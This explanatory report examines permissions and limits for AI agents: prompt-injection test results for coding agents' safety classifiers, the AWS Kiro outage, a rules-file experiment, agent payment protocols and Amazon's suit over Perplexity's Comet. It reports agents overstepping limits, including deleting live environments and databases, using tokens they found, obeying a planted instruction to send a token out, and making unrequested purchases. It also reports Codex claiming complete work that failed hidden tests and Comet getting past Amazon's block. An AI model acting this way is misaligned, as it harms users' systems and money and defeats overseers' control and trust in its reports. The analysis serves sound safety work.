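| Agent and mode | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude Code, auto mode | 0% |
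| Claude Code, checks bypassed | 0.09% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, Auto-review | 5.83% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, full access | 19.03% |

Anthropic presents the first and third rows as a comparison of the two modes, but interpreting them requires the other rows. Claude resisted almost every attack with the checks off, so auto mode had almost nothing left to prevent. If the 0.09% is an average over the three Claude models in the test, it amounts to about two successful attacks in 2,160 attempts. Auto-review, by contrast, reduced successful attacks on Codex by more than two-thirds. The test is good evidence that the Claude models resisted these attacks better than GPT-5.6 Sol did, but weak evidence of which company has the better check.

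The results also warrant caution because the testers had tuned the attacks against an older Claude model and used their own browser connection, which lacked the protections each company builds into its own. And OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results. The general design is spreading nonetheless. *Auto Mode*, the documentation for the rival programming agent Qwen Code, describes a similar two-stage classifier that also sets aside broad allow rules.

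### When the check blocks the wrong thing

In March the complete check blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions from Anthropic employees' ordinary work. The first stage alone would have blocked 8.5%. A rate of 0.4% is low, but a long session contains many actions. If each harmless action has a 0.4% chance of a block, and the chances are independent, then for 26 actions:

1 − 0.996²⁶ ≈ 10%

Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll company, include at least one block, and cites this as evidence that the classifier is useful. By this calculation, false alarms alone could produce that figure if a typical session sent 26 harmless actions to the check, so the figure doesn't show how many blocks were correct.

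Jing, Chen and colleagues studied this problem in *Same Operation, Different Permission* (October 2026). They tested eight guardrails other than auto mode. Guardrails are programs that approve or block an agent's actions. Each of the paper's 50 scenarios keeps the action the same and changes only the evidence of permission. For example, a refund is allowed while a manager's delegation is in force and forbidden after the manager withdraws it, so a guardrail that always blocks refunds would get half of these cases wrong. Three security experts labelled the cases.

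On the 160 test cases, two of the guardrails made no mistakes. Another, which checks for harmful content rather than permission, allowed 72 of the 80 forbidden actions. Many blocks happened because a model failed to give a usable answer, not because it decided to block the action. When asked for a detailed review in a set format, one small model failed this way in 117 to 124 of the 160 cases. The system blocked the action each time, so counting only prevented actions would have made these failures look like good security.

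Claude Code also fails closed, refusing to run an action if Anthropic's server returns no verdict on it. Google chose the opposite for its quota checks after the 2025 outage. Failing closed makes more sense for an agent that might delete something, but it lets a fault at Anthropic stop work for many customers at once.

Adding another reviewer can prevent wrong approvals but also block many legitimate requests. In a second set of tests, taken from public examples of access-control software, Jing and colleagues' best model wrongly approved one of the 448 requests it should have refused and correctly approved 757 of the 767 it should have allowed. Requiring a second guardrail to agree eliminated the wrong approval, along with 171 of the correct ones. The researchers warn that frustrated users may respond by disabling the guardrail or granting broader permissions. The prompts that auto mode replaced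 had already led users to do this.

### Checking actions or isolating the agent

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) reports that Anthropic staff told him almost everyone at the company uses auto mode. One of them, Cat Wu, said, "we've pretty much mitigated every attack". But any check that judges actions will sometimes misjudge one. The other approach is to isolate the agent.

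Isolation limits what an action can reach, even if the action has been misjudged. Claude Code's sandbox, for example, uses the operating system to restrict which files a command can change and which network addresses it can contact. These restrictions don't depend on what the user meant by "clean up", so the ambiguous requests that the classifier failed on in Ji and colleagues' test wouldn't change them.

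Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but laborious, because someone has to configure each new capability, and any task that needs the network or the rest of the computer breaks the isolation. A sandboxed command can still delete the project folder it is working in. Sandboxing also leaves open whether an agent should use credentials that it has inherited from a developer and needs for the task.

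The sandbox can run alongside the classifier and limit the damage when the classifier misses something. Anthropic turned on only the classifier for everybody, so a user or an administrator has to enable the sandbox. Soldani lists whether to enforce the sandbox among the decisions each organisation must make for itself.

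## The Amazon agent that inherited an engineer's permissions

Claude Code's automatic check reviews actions one at a time, but an agent's credentials determine what those actions can reach. Developers often run an agent under their own login, which gives it the same permissions they have. In December 2025 an AWS engineer used Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, with a role that allowed more than it should have, and a customer-facing service went down. (In AWS, a role is a set of permissions that a person or program can take on.) Amazon and the Financial Times disagree about how much the agent had to do with the outage.

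### Two accounts of the outage

In February 2026 the Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported a 13-hour interruption to an AWS service. The service was Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they are spending on AWS, in one of the company's two Regions in mainland China. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, engineers had let Kiro, AWS's AI coding tool, make changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment" in which the service ran. AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the person using them and gave them the same permissions. The engineers didn't need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require.

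Amazon blamed "user error", specifically a misconfigured role, and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. A spokesperson told The Stack that the role had "broader permissions than expected" and called this "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue". Amazon also said that no customers had contacted it about the interruption and that its core services kept running.

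Neither side disputes that Kiro was in use or that the engineer's role was too broad. The deletion is less certain because it rests on anonymous sources. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied it. Amazon called the interruption brief but did not say how long it lasted. The Financial Times also reported a second outage involving another Amazon coding assistant. Amazon said it was "entirely false" that a second event had affected AWS, then told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in the company.

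Amazon is right that a script or a careless engineer with the same permissions could have done the same damage. But that doesn't show whether an engineer working by hand would have deleted a live environment to fix a fault. Amazon also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. Testing that would require error rates for changes made with and without the tools. Amazon's statement didn't include those rates, and one outage can't show that AI tools make mistakes more common.

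Amazon's other defence was that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but the product's documentation from mid-2026 is more mixed. Kiro's *Autopilot* says that in the editor's default mode, the agent changes files and runs commands without asking at each step, although Kiro's *Privacy and security* adds that unrecognised commands need approval in both of the editor's modes. The command-line version requires approval for everything except reading by default, and the documentation warns users never to approve all tools at once on production systems, the live systems that customers depend on.

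The documentation is newer than the incident, and Amazon has not said which version the engineer used or whether a prompt appeared. Any prompt would have gone to the engineer who had given Kiro the job, and who had more reason than a second approver to want it finished quickly.

### Permissions meant for a person

AWS explained the underlying problem in a security post in April 2026. An agent on a developer's computer uses whatever credentials the developer selects, often an administrator's login or a production role they already have. These permissions are broad because their holders are expected to use judgment. Someone who may delete any stored file can recognise live data and expects to answer for a mistake. An agent with the same permission may wrongly conclude that the data is unused, and it can make thousands of requests in seconds.

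Suppose an engineer deletes one server a minute and notices after five minutes that they are the wrong ones. The engineer would have deleted five servers, while an agent that deletes 10 a second would have deleted 3,000 in the same time. In this sense, nobody had chosen a limit for Kiro, because it worked within one that AWS had set for a person.

*An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes a similar accident outside Amazon. The engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code to update a website. A set-up mistake on a new laptop made the live system look safe to delete, and the agent destroyed it, along with a database holding years of course data. AWS staff helped him restore the data. He wrote that letting the agent make and execute the changes had removed safety checks that should have prevented the deletion.

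The usual remedy is least privilege, which means giving each person or program only the permissions its task requires. For agents, this works best when the agent has a separate identity, with its own account and role. An administrator can then narrow the agent's permissions without affecting the engineer's, see in the logs which of them acted, and shut the agent out if something goes wrong. AWS also advises organisations to assume that an agent will eventually use every permission it has, and to ask how much damage it could do with each one.

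A security team can attach a maximum, called a permission boundary, to the agent's role. The agent can then do only what both allow:

effective permissions = role ∩ boundary

If the role allows reading, writing and deleting but the boundary allows only reading and writing, the agent can't delete. But a boundary attached only to that role doesn't limit the agent if a developer gives it an ordinary administrator's login.

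AWS described another control for this case in a March 2026 post. It labels requests that an agent makes through certain AWS-run connecting servers, so a company can write a rule that blocks labeled deletion requests but still lets the engineer whose credentials the agent is using delete things by hand. The label is missing if the agent bypasses those servers and runs an ordinary command, as coding agents often can. AWS also announced that it would stop requiring a separate permission to use the servers, because customers wanted agents to work with their existing permissions. An agent therefore inherits the engineer's permissions by default unless someone writes a rule against it.

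An agent that starts with least privilege can also gain more access than it needs. AWS warns that developers often add permissions as an agent takes on new work and don't remove the old ones, so a role that began as read-only can end up able to delete data in several services.

### Peer review and a usage target

After the December incident, Amazon trained staff and made peer review mandatory for production access. The Stack noted that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer, or whether the rule covers agents' access. A colleague's review would have supplied the missing second approval, but it does not narrow the role's permissions. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that engineers should generally not be able to run commands in production at all.

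A second dispute followed in March 2026, after several outages on Amazon's shopping site. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*, relays a Financial Times report that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer to sign off on AI-assisted changes. Amazon denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools. It said only one of the outages involved such a tool, when an engineer followed bad advice the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. It also said none of the outages involved AI-written code or AWS.

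*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites a CNBC report that Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, planned to add "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical parts of the shop. The Financial Times had seen two versions of a document for the same meeting, and the later one no longer listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in the outages. NDTV later described a 90-day programme, first reported by Business Insider, that required two reviews for each change to 335 important retail systems. The two-review rule is compatible with Amazon's denial if it also applied to changes made without AI.

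Meanwhile, Amazon was pushing its staff to use these tools more. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that managers wanted 80% of developers to use AI for coding every week and tracked how many did. In November 2025, a few weeks before the Cost Explorer outage, Amazon used an internal memo to steer engineers towards Kiro and away from competitors' products, according to Reuters' *Amazon pushes in-house AI coding tool Kiro over competitors', memo shows* (2025).

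No public evidence shows that the usage target caused the outage. But the target measured only whether people used the tools, so an engineer who gave Kiro a production role counted towards it as much as one who gave Kiro a narrow role. An anonymous Amazon engineer told Nolan that some people had become so reliant on AI that "they stop reviewing the code altogether". A usage target adds to the pressure for efficiency that Rasmussen described.

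### Different approval for different actions

Requiring a colleague's approval for everything would slow harmless work and cause approval fatigue. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* instead varies the approval required by action and system. Its full scheme, published in October 2026, is for agents on Kubernetes (software that runs programs across many servers). It also covers proposed changes and staging (a rehearsal copy of the live system).

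| Action | Development | Staging | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic |
| Propose a change | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic, but a person must accept the proposal |
| Make a change | Automatic | Automatic, with a notice to staff | Needs approval |
| Delete | Needs approval | Needs approval | Forbidden |

When a change needs approval, the approver sees the exact command and a preview of its effect. The approval covers only that command, and it expires. An agent that repeatedly fails to fix the same fault loses permission to continue and must hand the problem to a person.

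Under this scheme, an agent could have proposed rebuilding Cost Explorer's environment but could not have deleted it. A rule on the server that controls the whole system rejects deletions by agents, even if the approval software has failed. The rule also stops an agent from reducing a program's running copies to zero, which would also take a service down.

But the rule recognises agents by their accounts, so an agent working under an engineer's login would look like the engineer, and its deletion would go through. The scheme therefore works only if agents have separate identities. Systems must also be named correctly, because the approval rule identifies production systems by names that begin with "prod-". A set-up mistake like Grigorev's could make an agent treat a live system as a test copy.

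*Containing the Autonomous Operator* reports no measurements. It works through four imagined failures and argues that its controls would stop them. It also acknowledges that a permitted action may still be unwise, and that leaving the decision to reviewers brings back delay and approval fatigue. Forbidding deletion has a drawback too, since an engineer who needs to remove a broken component during an outage must do it personally.

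### A rules file against an enforced gate

Many teams use an easier method and write their limits in a rules file, a page of instructions that the agent reads along with the code. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) tested such a file on Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenCode running a DeepSeek model. Dhuri switched off the agents' permission prompts to study the file separately, and published the hypotheses and analysis code before the experiment.

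In one part, three of the agents faced four kinds of temptation on a simulated system:

- A service refused a request, but an old route marked "do not use" would have completed the job.
- The agent's access token didn't work, but a more powerful one was lying in a file, and the instructions described a command that destroyed data.
- Text that the agent had to read told it to send its token to another address.
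- A file recommended an invented software package.

Each agent worked on five small projects per temptation, once with no rules file, once with a rules file of about 300 words, and once with a neutral file of similar length. For the first three temptations, Dhuri also built a gate, a simple program without AI that blocked a fixed list of requests. The gate was on in the first two conditions and off in the third. The table shows the number of runs in which an agent sent a forbidden request.

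| Temptation | No file, gate on | Rules file, gate on | Neutral file, gate off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden route | 1 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 1 of 15 |
| Destructive command | 0 of 15 | 1 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| Planted instruction | 2 of 15 | 1 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| Total | 3 of 45 | 2 of 45 | 7 of 45 |

The gate blocked every forbidden request in the first two columns. In the third column, a request reached the simulated service in all seven runs, and the service refused the three destructive requests. The package test had no gate, and the only agent to add the package did so with the neutral file.

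The difference between three attempts and two is no evidence that the rules file helped. Dhuri had set a minimum of 20 runs per condition for a verdict, but there were only 15 because the prepaid credit for Gemini CLI ran out. More seriously, the script mistakenly ran the first two conditions only with the gate, although Dhuri had planned to run them both with and without it. The experiment therefore can't show how often the rules file alone would have prevented a forbidden action from succeeding.

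OpenCode made all five attempts behind the gate. Claude Code and Codex made none in 60 runs, but the true rate could still be as high as about 5%. With the gate off, Codex once sent its token to the planted address.

One result suggests that the file can influence an agent, though five runs with it and five without are too few to be sure. In the destructive test, OpenCode used a powerful token it had found in every run without the file. When the file included a rule against using credentials it hadn't been given, OpenCode tried the token in only one run, and the gate blocked the request. Agents consulted a person before the destructive command in 8 of 15 runs with the file and 11 of 15 without it, so the file did not make them more likely to ask.

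In the other part of the experiment, all four agents wrote code for ordinary tasks, and Dhuri checked the results with tests the agents couldn't see. Automatic checkers flagged 31 possible bugs, but all were false alarms, so the rules file had no bugs of these kinds to prevent. The file lowered the average share of hidden tests passed from 98.2% to 90.9%, almost entirely because Codex's score fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. The other three agents' scores changed by less than 2.5 percentage points.

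Two of the rules conflicted. One told agents to do exactly what the task asked, and the other told them to require a special key for requests that someone might send twice, so that a repeated payment, for example, would take effect only once. Codex required the key in places the task hadn't mentioned, and the hidden tests never supplied it. In 11 of 36 steps, Codex passed its own tests and reported that the work was complete, but failed more than half of the hidden tests. Codex's reading of the rule was defensible, and Dhuri wrote both the file and the tests. Still, a team that relies on such a file can't assume every agent will read it the same way.

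The gate did not depend on the agent's reading, but it could block only what Dhuri had listed. Amazon had not expected the engineer's role to be so broad, so a list of specific dangers might have missed the one that mattered. A general ban on deletions by agents in production requires less foresight, but an agent allowed to edit a live database can overwrite the records it isn't allowed to delete.

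## Spending limits for agents that buy things

A payment card gives an agent broad permissions, much as the engineer's role did at Amazon. The issuer set the credit limit for a person who would decide on each purchase. An agent with the card number can spend up to that limit at almost any shop, unless someone adds a narrower limit. Several companies now offer ways to add one, and they differ in who chooses it.

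### How a mandate lets an agent pay

In September 2025, Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a set of open rules for purchases by agents. It has since donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops login standards. AP2 relies on mandates, which are digitally signed records of what a user has authorised. The signature shows who approved the mandate and whether anyone has altered it.

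A Checkout Mandate covers the goods and goes to the shop. A Payment Mandate covers the money and goes to the companies that handle the payment. Each can be open, meaning that it sets conditions for a future purchase, or closed, meaning that it approves a particular one. A user who is present at the checkout signs the closed mandates directly. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* also covers purchases in the user's absence. Its sample mandates are for a pair of gold sneakers, from one named shop, for at most $200:

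1. The user asks for the sneakers, and the agent drafts open mandates that list the acceptable item, the shop and the maximum price.
2. A "trusted surface", a screen run by ordinary software without a language model, shows the user these limits. The user approves them, for instance with a fingerprint, and the software signs the mandates. They work only with this agent's digital key.
3. The user leaves. The agent finds the sneakers for $199, and the shop returns a signed checkout with the item and price.
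4. The agent signs closed mandates for that checkout.
5. The credential provider, such as a digital wallet, checks the payment against the open mandate and issues a token, which stands in for the card number.
6. The shop checks the item against the user's conditions, and its payment processor checks that the payment belongs to this checkout.
7. The shop and the processor return signed receipts.

If the sneakers cost $201, the check in step 5 should fail. AP2 requires ordinary code for these checks because it assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection and treats every agent as a possible attacker. The $200 is therefore a hard limit for the agent. A shop that isn't sure what the user wants can also refuse to continue until the user returns to confirm.

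A mandate can also limit the dates, the payment method, the number of purchases and their total cost. To enforce a total budget, the credential provider has to keep a running sum and reject any purchase that would take the sum over the budget.

Under AP2, the agent drafts the spending limits and the user signs them. AP2 doesn't supply default amounts, so if the agent leaves out a maximum price and the user doesn't notice, the only limit is the card's own. An expiry date is also optional. The AP2 specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, recommends the shortest period that lets the agent finish, and its sample mandates last an hour. In one version of the scheme, the agent's provider signs with its own key instead of the user's, so the record is only as reliable as the provider.

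The documentation could mislead programmers about the price limit. It defines the limit in cents, and the sample mandate uses 20000 for $200, but a shorter example next to the definition uses 100.50, which looks like dollars. Software that read 20000 as dollars would let the agent spend $20,000. Citigroup's trader made a similar mistake by typing a value into a field for units.

### Card networks and the ChatGPT wallet

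Under Agent Pay, which Mastercard announced in April 2025, Mastercard registers and verifies agents, and the cardholder decides what a registered agent may buy. The announcement included no standard spending limit or time period, so these depend on the app where the cardholder sets up the agent.

Visa announced in June 2026 that agents in OpenAI's products would be able to pay with its cards. The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay* reports that users set spending caps, merchant restrictions and the amount above which the agent must ask for approval. The agent could in principle buy from more than 175 million merchant locations, but Global News reports that it may use cards only at merchants OpenAI has approved, and that customers must approve each payment during the trial. Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) adds that the two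 companies didn't yet know exactly what users would see.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet on 13 November 2026 with Visa, Mastercard and American Express. It began with American ChatGPT Pro subscribers and works through dots, OpenAI's personal agents. *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (Constantin, 2026) describes how a purchase works. The user reviews the items, total and card, then approves with a check such as Face ID. The card network issues a token, so neither the agent nor the shop sees the real card number. Each approval also creates a record of what the user allowed.

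| Scheme | Amount | Merchants | Time | If nobody chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP2 | The user signs a limit that the agent drafted | Same | Same | The card's own limits apply |
| Mastercard Agent Pay | The cardholder | The cardholder | Depends on the agent's app | The card's own limits apply |
| Visa with OpenAI, trial stage | The user, within built-in limits | OpenAI approves them, and the user can narrow the list | Each approval covers one payment | No payment |
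| ChatGPT Wallet | The user approves each total | The user approves each purchase | Each approval covers one purchase | No payment |

OpenAI set ChatGPT Wallet's most important limit, which requires a person to approve every purchase. Approval fatigue should be less of a problem than in programming, since most people make far fewer purchases in a week than a coding agent makes requests in an afternoon. But Constantin reports that OpenAI eventually wants users to delegate purchases without approving each one, within limits on spending, categories or time periods. OpenAI is starting with a small group to learn from real use.

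In *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, Wagman (2026), a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, welcomes the planned change and argues that an agent that needs approval for every purchase is just "a faster checkout button". That description is a little unfair, because finding the right product often takes longer than paying for it. Still, an agent that has to wait for its owner's approval can't buy concert tickets the moment they go on sale.

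### The $75 shirt

Suppose a user asks an agent to find a shirt under $80. The user wants suggestions, but the agent orders one for $75. The example is a variation on one by Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, where the user says outright not to buy. Several companies hold accurate records of what happened:

| Record | Who holds it | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
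| Conversation | The agent's provider | The user asked the agent to find a shirt |
| Login permission | The shop and the agent's provider | The user had let the agent use the shop account |
| Order | The shop | An order for one shirt came through that account |
| Charge | The card company | The shop charged $75 to the user's card |

None of these records shows that the user authorised this purchase. The user may have approved the login weeks earlier for a different job, and the shop normally can't see the conversation. A spending cap doesn't help, because $75 is less than $80. The cap only limits the price if the agent is allowed to buy:

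purchase authorised = permission to buy AND price ≤ $80

The price is acceptable, but the agent doesn't have permission to make the purchase. In Armesto and Kolb's terms, the purchase doesn't fit the task the person meant (σ).

ChatGPT Wallet would have shown the user the shirt and the price before any payment. Under AP2, the shop should refuse an order without a signed mandate. But if the agent misunderstood the request, it might draft a mandate to "buy one shirt, up to $80", and a hurried user might sign it, which would leave a complete chain of evidence for a purchase the user never wanted.

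An older version of AP2 distinguishes two kinds of mistake. If the agent picks the wrong item and the user approves the final cart, the signed cart is the key evidence. If the agent breaks the limits while the user is away, investigators can compare the order with the signed limits. This is only guidance, because each payment network writes its own liability rules.

Luitel proposes giving each task a reference number, which every company involved would record along with limits such as "search only, no purchase". The shop would check those limits before taking the order. This would stop a prohibited purchase if the agent's provider had translated the request correctly. If it hadn't, the records would at least show where the mistake occurred.

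### Who pays for the shirt

US law treats credit and debit cards differently. The Truth in Lending Act limits a credit card holder's liability for unauthorised use to $50, and an issuer that wants to enforce a charge must prove it was authorised. Use is unauthorised if the person using the card had no "actual, implied, or apparent authority" and the cardholder received no benefit.

The user can argue that the agent had no actual authority to buy, but the issuer can reply that the agent appeared to have authority because the user had connected it to a card and a shop account. The user would also have to return the shirt, since keeping it would mean benefiting from the purchase.

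Regulation E, the rule for debit cards, is harsher on the consumer here. If a consumer gives someone a card or login, that person's transfers usually don't count as unauthorised until the consumer tells the bank to stop accepting them. A user who gave the agent a debit card could lose the full $75. Both rules refer to a person, however, and how they apply to software is unsettled.

In practice the user would probably return the shirt and might have to pay the postage. If the shop didn't accept returns, the user would probably bear the loss unless the bank or the agent's provider agreed to cover it. Neither rule assigns the loss to the provider whose agent misread the request.

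The card networks could give users more protection than the law does. Visa's Jack Forestell told Global News that in a dispute Visa would ask, as usual, whether the consumer intended the purchase and whether the merchant processed it correctly. The user didn't intend to buy the shirt, but the shop made no mistake, so a refund at the shop's expense would penalise a business that couldn't have known the purchase was unintended.

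Larger losses raise the same problem. Wagman imagines an agent that plans a family holiday within a $5,000 budget. It books non-refundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. Every payment is within the limit, and every merchant delivers what the agent ordered. She suggests deciding in advance who is liable, for example the party that could have prevented the harm most cheaply. For the shirt, this would probably be the agent's provider, the only company that had seen the request. But providers would then need protection against users who regret a purchase and claim they never wanted it, which is one reason to keep signed records.

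### India's ceiling on automatic payments

India's central bank, the Reserve Bank of India, sets one of these limits for everyone in the country. It normally requires extra authentication for online card payments, such as a one-time password. Since 2019 it has allowed an exception for recurring payments like subscriptions. The customer authenticates once to set up the arrangement, and later payments below a ceiling need no further authentication. The bank must notify the customer at least 24 hours before each payment, and the customer can cancel.

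The Reserve Bank of India (RBI) set the ceiling at ₹2,000 in 2019, announced an increase to ₹5,000 in December 2020 and raised it to ₹15,000 (less than $200) in June 2022. For the 2022 increase, it cited requests to cover larger payments such as insurance premiums and school fees, so the evidence was mainly about payments the limit blocked rather than losses from fraud. In December 2023, it allowed up to ₹100,000 for insurance premiums, mutual funds and credit card bills.

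Customers can choose a lower maximum for a payment that varies, but neither they nor a bank or app can waive the ceiling. This protects people who never look at their settings, but it also restricts those who would accept more risk. When the RBI began to enforce the rules in October 2021, many subscriptions failed because banks and merchants hadn't adapted their systems.

The ceiling wouldn't cover most shopping by agents, because the exception is for recurring payments and agents usually make single purchases at different shops. In October 2025, OpenAI, the payment company Razorpay and the National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI), which runs the country's instant payment system, UPI, announced a trial of purchases through ChatGPT. The trial relied on existing UPI features instead of a separate rule for agents. One feature lets the user set aside money for a particular merchant and make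 several purchases from it. Another, UPI Circle, lets someone pay from another person's account. NPCI introduced it in 2024 with limits of ₹5,000 per payment and ₹15,000 per month when the account holder doesn't approve each payment.

A fixed ceiling needs regular revision. *Approval threshold* (Rijo, 2026) gives the example of US public purchasing, where Congress in 1994 let officials make purchases of up to $2,500 without competing quotes. The government adjusts the threshold for inflation, and a 2025 rule raised it to $15,000. The RBI has instead changed its ceiling by separate decisions. Either way, an increase must be announced publicly, unlike a user's private decision to click "don't ask again".

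### The AI AGENT Act

The main American proposal on shopping agents, the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), contains no comparable ceiling. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, introduced the bill (S. 5051) on 21 July 2026, and it is not yet law. It was still pending in the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation when the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) analysed it.

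Under the bill, users could authorise an agent to act for them on large online platforms, on the same terms as a user. Warner's June draft applied to platforms with at least 50 million American customers or subscribers, as Tech Policy Press reported. The bill has three other main parts:

- Agents must follow users' instructions, avoid self-dealing, protect their data and keep records of actions in real time. Users can't waive these duties.
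- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) registers agent providers, can remove those that break the rules, and writes standard terms for delegating authority to an agent.
- The National Institute of Standards and Technology identifies or develops technical standards for proving that a user gave an agent permission, limiting that permission and revoking it.

The bill would therefore leave spending limits to users, though the FTC could influence them through the standard terms. The provider's duty to follow instructions would help the user who only wanted shirt suggestions, because the provider would have breached that duty. But Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill doesn't allocate losses among consumers, sellers, platforms and providers when an agent exceeds its authority. The bill also doesn't settle when an agent's purchase legally binds the user. Luitel adds that the bill doesn't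 expressly require records connecting the user's request to the final charge across all the companies involved.

Warner has separately asked the Treasury to develop rules for AI agents in financial services, according to Biometric Update.

### Project Vend

In Project Vend, Anthropic and the AI safety company Andon Labs tested what happens when a model controls a small business's money. Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in spring 2025. The shop consisted mainly of a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payments. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices, decided when to reorder and dealt with customers on the office's chat system. Andon Labs' staff did the physical work.

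Claudius started with about $1,000 and was told in its instructions that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. By the end, the business was worth less than $800. Customers talked Claudius into discounts and free items, and it sold metal cubes at a loss. It also did not accept an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online.

A cap on purchases would have reduced some of these losses, since Claudius spent heavily on the cubes. But it would not have stopped Claudius from giving away stock it had already bought. Preventing that would have required a limit on pricing, such as a minimum margin or a person's approval for discounts.

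In a second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, it switched to newer models and gave Claudius better tools for tracking stock and costs. Claudius also had to research prices and delivery times before making a customer an offer. Another agent, Seymour Cash, became chief executive and decided requests for discounts and refunds. The business expanded to New York and London, and weekly losses became rare.

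Seymour Cash, the chief executive, approved about eight requests for lenient treatment for every one it refused. It ran on the same underlying model as Claudius, so it probably shared Claudius's eagerness to please. Banks are supposed to keep their risk departments independent of their traders to avoid a similar problem. Anthropic gave more credit to the new procedures and tools than to Seymour Cash, but it changed the models at around the same time, so the results can't show how much each change contributed.

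A version in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom did worse, losing more than $1,000 after journalists persuaded it to give away nearly everything, including a PlayStation. Anthropic and its partners had accepted losses like these in advance as the cost of an experiment, but a family that loses $1,000 to its shopping agent hasn't agreed to that risk.

### Should users set the limits?

The case for letting users set the limits is that they know what they can afford and what they want. A $200 purchase may be trivial for one household and a week's food for another. Someone who wants an agent to book flights also needs a higher limit than someone who only reorders paper towels. A single national ceiling would be wrong for most users. Businesses already set such limits for their own agents. Rijo describes an advertising agent that may spend up to $20,000 per transaction. When it proposes a $25,000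 television purchase, the software holds the order until a person approves it. The protocol's documentation calls the limit "a human decision, not a technical default".

Many people never choose their own spending limit. In *The Power of Suggestion* (2001), the economists Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea studied an American company that began enrolling new employees in its pension plan automatically. Participation rose from 49% to 86%, and many of those enrolled kept the default contribution and investment. If a wallet suggests a limit of $500 a month, a large share of its users may keep it, and the company that chose the figure will in effect have set their limit. Even businesses use limits they didn't choose. Rijo reports that the code of an open-source agent for buying advertisements caps each proposal to move money between campaigns at 30% of the total budget.

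People change defaults that annoy them, as Claude Code's users did when they allowed whole programming languages to avoid prompts. A low default spending limit would protect users who ignore their settings, but others may raise it much further than they need. Making the limit harder to raise than to lower could partly address this. *AESP* (Wang, 2026) proposes a payment system in which an agent can't raise its own limit, and the owner needs a fingerprint or similar check to do so. The paper aims to automatically block at least 90% of unauthorised payments while blocking or referring to the owner at most 5% of legitimate ones. It describes how to test this but reports no results.

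A provider's incentives can also affect the spending limit it sets. OpenAI takes no share of purchases through ChatGPT Wallet for now, so it gains little directly from a high limit. Wagman warns that this could change if agent companies start to earn fees or advertising money from merchants. A company paid per sale would profit from a high default limit, even when its users had to pay for purchases they didn't want.

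## Amazon's lawsuit over Perplexity's shopping agent

A user can give an agent a budget and sign a payment mandate, but the shop can still refuse to deal with the agent. Amazon refused Comet, a web browser with a built-in AI agent from the AI company Perplexity, and sued Perplexity in November 2025 when the agent kept shopping on Amazon's site. The agent had its users' consent and worked through their Amazon accounts, so the dispute is about whether a customer's permission is enough when Amazon has refused.

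### How Comet got into the store

Comet runs on the user's own computer, much as Google Chrome does. The appeals court's opinion, *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (Judge Milan Smith, 2026), describes what happens when a user who is logged in to Amazon asks the agent for a 12-pack of soft drinks. The agent takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. The browser carries out these instructions under the user's login. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly.

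Comet's shopping agent looked to Amazon like a person using Chrome. Every browser sends websites a user-agent string, a line of text that names the software, and Comet sent Chrome's.

In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, Amazon's lawyer Moez Kaba (2025) traces the dispute to November 2024, when Perplexity was placing customers' orders through a few Amazon accounts that it managed itself. Perplexity agreed to stop and to keep its agents out of the store until the companies had agreed on terms. Amazon detected Comet's agent in the store in August 2025. According to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon blocked it on 19 August, and within 24 hours Perplexity released an update that got past the block. The companies dispute whether Perplexity knowingly altered the user-agent string to do this.

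On 31 October Amazon demanded that Perplexity stop presenting Comet as Chrome, identify its agents and respect Amazon's decisions about them. On 4 November Perplexity called the demand "a bully tactic" in a blog post (Semafor, *Perplexity cries ‘bully’ over Amazon’s legal threats*, 2025), and Amazon sued the same day.

### Whose permission counts

Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a federal anti-hacking law from the 1980s, and a similar California law. Its main federal claim relies on a provision that covers anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, or exceeds their authorisation, and obtains information. A private company must also show a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. Amazon counted the hours its staff had spent detecting and blocking Comet towards that loss.

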